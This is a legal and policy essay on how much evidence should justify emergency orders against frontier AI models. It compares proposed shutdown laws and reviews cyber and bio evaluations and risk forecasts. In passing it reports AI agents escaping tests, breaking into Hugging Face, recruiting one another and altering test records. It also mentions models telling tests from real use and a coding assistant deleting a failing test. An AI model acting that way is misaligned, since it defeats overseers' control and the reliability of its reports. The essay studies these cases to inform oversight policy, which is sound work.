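An evaluation can show what a model can do before anyone uses it to cause harm. The best public evidence concerns cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared Anthropic's Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at writing code that exploits known flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

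It was less clear how much Mythos had improved at finding flaws. Twenty-one organisations reported 262% more serious flaws in May 2026 than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

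Government testers reached a similar conclusion about attacks. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview completed one simulation in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. In November 2025, the institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February, and the newest models then exceeded the revised trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026).

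These results prove that the models have dangerous skills, but they do not show how much damage anyone will do with them. ExploitGym, one of the tests in Epoch AI's index, turns off standard security protections that real attackers would face. A month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) found that many security specialists thought governments had overreacted. A month was too short to tell whether they were right, particularly as Anthropic had given the model only to selected organisations. The Hugging Face break-in two months later showed that models could use such skills against real systems.

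A developer could also argue that withdrawing one model achieves little if others soon match it. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead, a typical leading model would match it in about seven months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already think it impossible to keep such abilities from malicious users. Even so, a few months' delay could help if defenders used it to repair their software.

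Developers' own risk assessments are harder to check. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached its "critical" level of cyber ability. In OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, that label covered models able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra had reached the level and that only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

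In August OpenAI had failed to establish that Astra was safe, but the *Benzene* case bars an agency from treating a lack of proof of safety as evidence of danger. By September OpenAI had made a positive finding that an agency could use.

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report the same August. In it, the company concluded that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The report also described a stronger "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding and other work but which Anthropic had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A judge should treat a developer's reassurance about its own product more cautiously than its warnings, because the developer has an obvious interest in being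 allowed to continue.

The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains difficult questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model answered 44% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. But answering questions is much easier than doing laboratory work.

In a randomised trial of practical laboratory work, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices attempted tasks related to making a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task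 about 1.4 times as likely. The range for that estimate was 0.7 to 2.6, so the trial did not rule out that AI made people worse.

This trial is the best evidence against an order based on AI's help to novices, but it tested models from mid-2025, and today's are far more capable. It also did not measure how much AI helps trained biologists. In August 2026, Axios published a list of warning signs that included Stanford researchers' use of AI to create a synthetic virus. An official who feared a biological attack would need a new trial with current models, which would take months.

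Evaluations of every kind may also become less reliable, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues found.

### Admissions

Leaders of AI developers now describe the danger as present. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that "the risks are clearly here", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* (2026). His Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and said that today's models could cause further losses of control.

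Such statements prove that a company knew about a danger, which would matter in a negligence lawsuit, but they are weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Critics point out that frightening claims advertise a product's power, and The Next Web notes that both companies kept releasing bigger models and preparing to go public while issuing their warnings.

A company's actions are more convincing than its statements when they go against its commercial interests. After the July incident, OpenAI paused part of its training for models it intended to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The delay is hard to dismiss as marketing because it gave competitors time to catch up.

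Documents filed with regulators for a share sale are also more reliable than social media posts, because a company can be liable for misleading investors. But lawyers protect their clients by listing even unlikely risks, so a warning about catastrophe in a filing shows that the company considered the risk worth disclosing, not that it thought a catastrophe likely.

In November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. In September, Fortune (2026) had quoted a researcher as saying, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

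These employees have seen models that outsiders have not, so their fears deserve attention. But an article based on anonymous sources is poor legal evidence. It is hearsay because it relies on statements made outside court by people the other side cannot question, and a federal trial judge would normally exclude it. Agencies have more freedom. The Supreme Court held in *Richardson v. Perales* (1971) that hearsay can count as substantial evidence in an agency hearing, though the hearsay in that case was signed reports by named doctors. An official who read the Axios article should use it as a reason to demand the companies' test results and interview their staff.

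### The three dangers since 2025

The phrase "speculative and remote" no longer describes the risk of cyberattacks, and it no longer fully describes the risk of loss of control. A developer could still use it, with some justification, about biological weapons.

| Danger | New evidence since May 2025 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Companies could not rule out that their models would help novices; AI outscored virologists on a written test | A trial showing that current models make novices more successful, or a real attack |
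| Large cyberattacks | Government tests of long simulated attacks; a real break-in that used unknown flaws | An estimate of how much damage one model would add when rivals have similar skills |
| Loss of control | Agents escaped tests and attacked a company without instructions; several organisations reported similar behaviour | Evidence that a system could resist shutdown or cause mass casualties |

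The Hugging Face break-in only partly fits the definition of loss of control. The agents acted outside OpenAI's control for days, but the company could stop the test runs once its staff understood what was happening. The incident makes a worse one easier to believe because it shows that agents under pressure to finish a task can seek wider access and recruit one another. It does not show how likely this behavior is to cause a catastrophe.

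### Forecasts

Only forecasts give numerical estimates of the worst outcomes. The newest large survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), collected answers in May and June from AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments).

The survey first asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance it will happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough probability of 16–18% for such an event by 2031.

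The experts also estimated the chance of a far worse catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Their answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

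Forecasters have disagreed most about extinction. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites another study in which a "concerned" group gave an estimate of 25% and a "skeptical" group gave 0.1%.

The forecasters' close agreement about smaller disasters is more useful to a government than any estimate of extinction risk. Fifty deaths is also a common threshold in AI bills. But the forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A faulty control system at a power station could cause such a disaster without any frontier model, so even a 70% forecast would not justify restricting frontier models.

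### The dispute over risk probabilities

In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use extinction estimates at all. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

- **Past cases.** Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from earlier crashes, but no earlier event closely resembles extinction by AI.
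- **Theory.** Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the frequency of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable model of AI development.
- **Personal judgement.** A forecaster can ask people to trust a guess because of a good track record, but skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction.

Track records are especially unhelpful for rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was more accurate. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without anyone being able to prove it.

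They also argue that legitimacy requires a government to explain to people why it is limiting their freedom, and that "an expert guessed 10%" is not an explanation. The German court in the collider case made a similar demand, for a coherent account of how the disaster would happen.

The argument is convincing when applied to a single number offered without reasons. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore probability, because an official who does nothing is also assuming that the risk is low enough to accept. It applies less to disasters that kill about 50 people, because past cyberattacks and industrial accidents provide some comparable cases. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that little evidence could change anyone's mind about AI extinction. The incidents of 2026 are evidence that could, at least about whether models will act outside their instructions.

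Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, proposes asking experts for more than one number. He imagines a six-sided die of which a person has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. There are three reasonable answers to questions about rolling a star:

- **Belief** is 1/6, because the evidence supports only one star.
- **Plausibility** is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have stars.
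- **Probability** is about 1/3, if the unseen sides resemble the seen ones.

The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance. Two experts might both say there is a 25% chance of extinction, one with strong evidence for and against it and the other with almost no evidence. For the second expert, belief could be as low as 0.1% and plausibility as high as 99.7%.

The two experts should have different effects in law. Under a statute that requires harm to be "likely", officials need evidence pointing to harm, so the second expert would be of little help. A precautionary statute might let officials act on plausibility, but even European judges want some scientific support for the danger. With Lohn's method, a judge could at least tell whether an expert was reporting evidence or ignorance, though the method depends on experts judging their own certainty honestly.

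### How much evidence to demand

The "evidence dilemma" arises because AI improves faster than researchers can study its effects. Bengio and colleagues describe evidence about the risks as slow to emerge and hard to assess. The July incident illustrates the delay. Agents began leaving messages in May, but the public did not get a full account until late August. The government's June order against Anthropic lasted only 18 days, so an emergency can begin and end before anyone has properly investigated it.

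In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that demands for better evidence can become a way to avoid acting. They compare the AI debate with those over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries called for more research to delay regulation. A high standard of proof also favours risks that are easy to measure over those that nobody has studied. They conclude that governments should begin with rules that produce evidence.

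One weakness of the comparison with tobacco is that by the mid-1960s scientists had studied large numbers of smokers who had died, whereas nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. An AI developer that asks for more evidence may therefore be stalling, or it may be right that the evidence is thin. But the proposal to make developers report incidents and allow outside testing does not depend on the comparison. It would burden them much less than a ban, so a government can justify it on weaker evidence.

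Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), whom California's governor asked for advice, similarly argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that evidence should include modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as harm that has already happened. They recommend public reporting, independent checks and protection for whistleblowers. Their broad definition of evidence suits a legislature, which may act on a reasonable prediction, but a judge reviewing an order against a particular company will ask how reliable each simulation or test is.

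### Would a court admit it?

Federal judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert by applying a test from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families claimed that a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects. Their experts relied on animal tests, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of earlier studies, although no published study of patients had found a link. The Supreme Court told trial judges to examine whether an expert's method was reliable, and the Ninth Circuit then reconsidered the case and excluded the families' experts.

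*Daubert* lists five things a judge may consider. No single one is decisive.

| Question | Forecast of an AI catastrophe | Evaluation of cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| Can others test it? | Not until the date has passed | Yes, if they have access to the model |
| Have other experts reviewed it? | They can review the survey method, but not the private judgement behind each answer | Often for public tests, rarely for a company's internal ones |
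| Is the error rate known? | No, for events this rare | Partly; Epoch AI gave a range of three to 13 months |
| Do standards control the method? | For the wording of questions, but not for how experts reason | For some tests, though testers use different settings |
| Do specialists accept it? | They disagree sharply | Widely as a measure of skill, much less as a prediction of harm |

A judge would probably not let an expert tell a jury that AI has a 10% chance of killing billions of people. The judge might let the same expert explain how an AI system could escape control and what happened in July 2026, because the other side could question those claims. A survey of forecasters might be admissible to show that experts disagree, but it would not prove that any of them is right.

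A good evaluation would have a much better chance of holding up, if the expert who presents it doesn't claim too much. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court let judges exclude an expert's opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. An expert could testify that a model completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts. To testify that the model will probably cause a blackout within six months, the expert would also need evidence about who has access to it, what they intend and how well power companies defend themselves.

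Evaluations of AI agents raise an unusual problem of authenticity. A judge would want to know whether the agents could have altered the test records, as some did in July, and whether a person had checked any analysis by another AI model. In 2025 federal rule-makers published a draft rule that would apply the reliability standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. Testers would have much stronger evidence if they kept records where a model could not reach them and repeated the test with a different model or a human analyst.

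*Daubert* does not bind an agency when it issues an emergency order, and judges reviewing the order would normally ask only whether the agency's reasoning was sound. The test matters more when a government or private group has to prove its case at trial. State courts may use other rules. In California, where the nonprofits are suing five AI developers, judges must also exclude speculative expert opinion. In the leading case there, *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), an expert projected that a small dental implant company could have earned hundreds of millions of dollars by becoming a world leader. The state's Supreme Court agreed that the trial judge could exclude his testimony because nothing in the company's record supported the projection.

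## Emergency triggers written for AI

Legislators, companies and campaigners have begun to write emergency powers specifically for AI. They disagree mainly about what must happen before anyone may stop a model and whether an official or a judge should decide. The table compares four texts: the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives; a draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress; Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), a proposed ballot measure; and the European Union's AI Act (2024), the only one that is already law.

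| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported | California ballot proposal | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident has occurred" | A "foreseeable, imminent risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control | AI has directly caused catastrophic harm or is "imminently likely" to | Restriction or recall is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Number | 10 deaths or $100 million for one kind of incident, none for the others | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Several, including 10 deaths or 100 people in hospital | None for harm |
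| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A new state commission | The European Commission |
| Standard of proof | None stated | Not reported | Substantial evidence | "Serious and substantiated concern" for safety measures, none stated for a recall |
| Role of the court | Reviews the order afterwards | Must approve the order first | Can review the commission's definitions | Can review the decision afterwards |
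| Duration | No limit | Not reported | Emergency changes to the definitions lapse after 180 days | No fixed limit |
| Penalties | Up to $20 million a day | Not reported | New civil and criminal penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | Introduced in July 2026 | Leaked in October 2026 | Submitted to the state in January 2026 | In force |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

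Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The bill would require companies to keep a working way to shut down their AI systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

The bill covers a company that offers other people access to an AI system, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. These thresholds would cover the largest developers, but not a start-up with little revenue that gave away the weights of a dangerous model. The department would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, so it could close some gaps in coverage.

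Each covered company would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder controls, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. This part of the bill might have helped Anthropic in June, when the company could not block foreign users without also blocking others.

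The emergency clause lets the Secretary issue an order after determining that a covered incident has occurred. There are four kinds:

1. **Resisting shutdown.** The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. **Unintended damage.** The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
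3. **Concealment.** The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. **Loss of control.** The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Of the triggers, only unintended damage requires anyone to have suffered harm. The definition of loss of control is so broad that ordinary faults could qualify. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The Secretary's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so he could not lawfully shut down a whole model over a deleted test. But the company would have to rely on that limit, because the trigger would give it little protection.

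The trigger is also too narrow because it requires an incident to have already occurred. The Secretary could not act on tests showing that a well-behaved model could help someone make a biological weapon. The sponsors describe a wider power than the bill grants. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", and quotes a supporter who thinks the government could act on a "credible risk". That phrase appears in the bill only in the passage on what companies' shutdown controls should be able to do.

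The same announcement presents the bill as a response to the June order against Anthropic's models and the July break-in at Hugging Face. The emergency clause might not have applied to either. In June, researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, but nobody had reported any of the four kinds of incident. The July break-in was certainly an incident, but it happened while OpenAI's agents were being tested, and the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing".

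The government would have a good argument that the exclusion doesn't cover what happened in July, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which must mean something more than red-teaming. Congress could settle this by adding that the exclusion ends when a test affects somebody else's computers.

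The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but does not need their consent. The bill sets no standard of proof for the finding that an incident occurred. A court would probably ask only whether the finding was reasonable and had support in the record. The bill also does not limit how long an order lasts or require the Secretary to lift it once the danger has passed.

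A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. That court has sided with the Pentagon against Anthropic, so a developer could not assume the judges would intervene quickly.

The bill is better on evidence than the export statute that Commerce used in June. The department could subpoena documents and witnesses. A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, and the Secretary would have to report the finding to Congress. But the report has no deadline, and nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws.

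Violating the emergency clause could cost a company $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. At that rate, the smallest company the bill covers would owe a year's AI revenue after 25 days. The department would first have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block the release or use of a model only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

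The numbers come from SB 53, California's law on frontier models, which uses them to define the risks that developers must assess and disclose. Publishing a plan for dealing with a danger costs a company much less than withdrawing a product, so a threshold that suits disclosure may not suit a shutdown. Anthropic also made the test stricter. In June, its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) suggested that an agency might restrict models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", whereas the leaked draft requires the risk to be imminent.

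Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and test the models periodically. If they found an imminent risk, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Commerce could then petition a federal judge to block the model, but it would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The judge would decide every question "without deference" to either, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause to the developer, its users and the public.

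Safety advocates replied that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. One objection was that it would let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the companies they test. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, adds that an evaluator chosen by the company might be the government's only source of information from inside it.

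Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft tells the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but the omission may matter less in practice because the judge would already have that danger in mind. Commerce could not get an order without showing a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage.

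The advocates' stronger objection is to the draft's limits on who else could suspend a model. No other agency or official could do so, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim found that the draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that orders against frontier developers would probably become harder to get than they are now. Such a law could have ended a suit like the one that four nonprofits filed in California a month later.

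Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so a judge should apply a meaningful standard. He accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".

The government's unexplained order in June supports him. Even Hashim, who thinks the draft puts Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety, describes it as the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted.

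Cimino compared the procedure with the law on urgent workplace dangers. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Labor Department has to ask a federal judge to stop a practice that threatens imminent death or serious injury. The judge can issue a temporary order, lasting at most five days, without first hearing from the employer. Mowshowitz replied that this is close to what he wants for AI, which is to stop the danger first and argue afterwards. The comparison supports Anthropic's bill only if the bill would let judges act as quickly.

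Cimino also wrote that the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If that is right, Commerce could avoid the judge and the new procedure's demanding test by sending another letter like the one it sent in June. Officials face almost no test under that older procedure, so the bill might not protect Anthropic from the treatment it most resents.

He promised to revise the wording on state laws to make it clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the numerical thresholds. He offered only to continue discussing the judge's role. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a Punchbowl report that Anthropic also objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction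 power", and that this was one of the disagreements that put a planned Senate bill on hold.

### Other American proposals

The critics mostly compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in July. An earlier draft of that bill relied on independent audits of large developers, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Both proposals would override some state laws on frontier models. But the FRONTIER Act requires standards and licences for evaluators, and it does not specifically bar state courts from suspending a model.

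Licensing would also affect emergency orders. A judge who must decide within days whether a model is dangerous will rely heavily on whoever has tested it, and would have more reason to trust an evaluator who had met a public standard. Hashim credits Anthropic's draft, however, with better provisions on companies' security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research.

The outline of another federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, uses the phrase "serious and immediate danger". The phrase sets no numerical threshold, so it could cover a disaster of any size that a court considered serious. But "immediate" may be harder to satisfy than "imminent". International courts have accepted that a danger can be imminent even if its date is unknown, whereas few people would call an attack expected next year immediate.

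California is considering an emergency power of its own. Its existing law mainly requires developers to disclose information. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft stricter rules. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived the idea of a "kill switch" from a bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

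California published its recommendations on 18 November. Under them, companies would have to develop verified ways to contain and shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

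Legislators would have to turn these recommendations into law, and their most important task would be defining the emergency. A judge could properly check the government's evidence only against a detailed definition, as in Canada's convoy case. The statute should also state how quickly a company can get a hearing.

The ballot proposal, which Alexander Oldham submitted in its amended form in January 2026, contains a much more detailed definition. It would create a California AI Safety Commission with power to issue emergency orders against "imminent catastrophic harm", in the words of the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. Until the commission wrote its own definition, it would need substantial evidence that an AI system had directly caused, or was imminently likely to directly cause, one of these harms:

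- the deaths of at least 10 people
- injuries that put at least 100 people in hospital
- damage to critical infrastructure that would disrupt essential services for more than 100,000 Californians for more than 24 hours
- interference with vote counting, voter registration or the certification of an election

A system operating outside human control could also justify an order, but only if that created an imminent risk of one of the listed harms. This trigger is better than the Kill Switch Act's because it would exclude the coding assistant that merely deleted a test. The proposal also sets a standard of proof, substantial evidence, while the Kill Switch Act sets none. That standard is fairly low, but the commission would have to show that harm was both likely and imminent, which is a demanding claim.

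The proposal exempts models whose weights anyone may freely use and modify. But a company would need an assessment before it released the weights.

### Europe, Britain and China

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A developer that refuses can face a large fine. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

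Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for safety measures only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article does not set the same condition for a recall, and a developer could reasonably complain about this because a recall is the harsher measure. European judges would still demand some evidence, as they did in the *Pfizer* case.

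A systemic risk is one that arises from the abilities of the most capable models and could widely affect things such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a concrete risk, and the Commission can then demand documents and access to the model. These powers should produce better evidence than Commerce published in June, but the Act sets no emergency timetable for using them. A developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, though it must normally comply while the case continues.

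Britain has no comparable power written for AI. In 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, argued that the government should be able to restrict public access to AI models in an emergency. Some MPs proposed an amendment on the subject in 2026. For now, ministers would probably have to use the Civil Contingencies Act, which would be difficult if their only evidence came from a laboratory.

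China has instead added AI to the emergency system it uses for other disasters. Its 2025 national emergency response plan includes AI safety among the risks officials must monitor. The underlying law applies to sudden events that cause or may cause serious harm to society, and it grades most of them on four levels of severity. Officials can act without a judge's approval. The "may cause" standard is easy to meet, and Chinese courts are unlikely to restrain the government if it exaggerates a danger. Grading is still useful because it gives officials options between doing nothing and declaring the gravest kind of emergency.

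### Harm, behaviour or capability

A legislature can base a trigger on harm that has happened, on something an AI system has done, or on what tests show it can do.

Harm is the easiest trigger to prove because officials can count deaths and measure losses. This kind of evidence supported the safety orders against vinyl chloride and the 737 MAX. A government would still have to show that a particular model caused the harm, which could take months if attackers had hidden how they worked. The greater problem is that a government can't act on this trigger until the first disaster has happened. That may be tolerable if the first disaster is likely to be small, but it makes harm a poor trigger for biological weapons.

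A trigger based on behaviour can work earlier. Investigators could use records of messages and actions to show what OpenAI's agents did in July, without predicting a catastrophe. But the trigger misses deliberate misuse, because a model that helps a terrorist as instructed has not resisted shutdown, hidden anything or escaped control. The Kill Switch Act might apply under its definition of unintended damage, but only after the attack.

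A behavioural trigger can also discourage developers from looking for incidents, since those with good monitoring will find more and face more orders. The Kill Switch Act counters this by fining companies that fail to report incidents, but it gives them 15 days to report after they learn of one. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models on 20 July, so under that rule it could have waited until 4 August. California's rule, which requires companies to report imminent threats within 24 hours, is much more useful in an emergency.

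A trigger based on capability would let officials act earliest, and it is the only kind that would let them stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights before anyone misuses them. But having a dangerous capability doesn't show that a model is likely to cause harm, and once rivals acquired the same capability, the trigger would apply to every leading model. Cimino describes Anthropic's aim as blocking models with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", which would make a more promising trigger. Testers can measure how often they get around a model's safeguards, which gives a court specific evidence to examine.

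Orders that prevent publication raise constitutional problems too. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) advises American lawmakers to prepare for challenges under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. The free speech argument is stronger against an order that stops a company from publishing model weights than against one that shuts down a system after it has attacked someone.

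A statute could set different triggers for different measures. It could let officials delay a release or limit it to vetted users when a system has a dangerous capability and weak safeguards. It could let them suspend a particular system because of its behaviour, and allow a complete shutdown only when harm has occurred or is imminent. More severe measures would then need stronger evidence, in the spirit of *Reserve Mining*.

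### Who should act first

The Kill Switch Act requires a company to comply with an order before contesting it, while Anthropic's draft requires the government to win in court before it can stop anything. Which approach is better depends on which mistake can be undone. If officials wrongly withdraw a model, its customers lose access, which can do real damage but usually only until access returns. If a judge spends a week deciding whether to block the publication of weights, the developer may publish them in the meantime.

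That supports letting an agency act first when a model is about to be published or is taking part in an attack. There is much less reason to let it act first against a year-long research programme, because a judge would have plenty of time to hear both sides.

Requiring a judge's approval also makes it harder for officials to use the threat of an order to win unrelated concessions, because they can't carry out the threat alone. Mowshowitz takes this danger seriously even though he wants the agency to act first. He proposes a formal power that companies can challenge quickly, which he thinks would be much better than the improvised use of export law in June.

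Anthropic's June framework contained a good compromise. An agency could impose a temporary restriction if a catastrophe were imminent, and the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. If that period had been seven days, Commerce would have had to justify its June order to a judge by June 19, eleven days before it withdrew the controls. The developer would not have needed to sue, and the government could not have avoided a ruling by waiting.

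Some of the dispute about Anthropic's draft also confuses the standard of review with the standard of proof. A judge who decides "without deference" examines the evidence independently, but the statute can still set how much evidence is enough. Congress could have the judge decide independently whether there is a serious possibility of mass casualties, without requiring Commerce to prove they are probable. The judge could then block action based on weak evidence, and the government could still act on an uncertain danger.

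### Numbers or judgement

With fixed numbers, companies know in advance what the law covers, and officials have a harder time treating a minor problem as an emergency. But fixed numbers also produce arbitrary differences between proposals. If an AI agent unexpectedly shut down a hospital network, killing 12 people and causing $150 million in damage, the event would meet the Kill Switch Act's definition of unintended damage and the ballot proposal's test, but it would fall far below the thresholds in Anthropic's draft.

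Numerical thresholds work best for harm that has already happened, because officials can count it. A predicted number is much easier to attack, as OSHA found in the asbestos case. If a statute required a risk to more than 50 people, the government could lose over an error like OSHA's, even though the danger was essentially the same.

The threshold in Anthropic's draft also sets the size of the harm but not its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths and an even chance of 60 deaths are both arguably "foreseeable" risks to more than 50 people. A judge could accept both, or reject the first because the harm is so unlikely. A better statute would state the required probability in words, such as "a serious possibility", and might allow a lower probability for a much greater harm.

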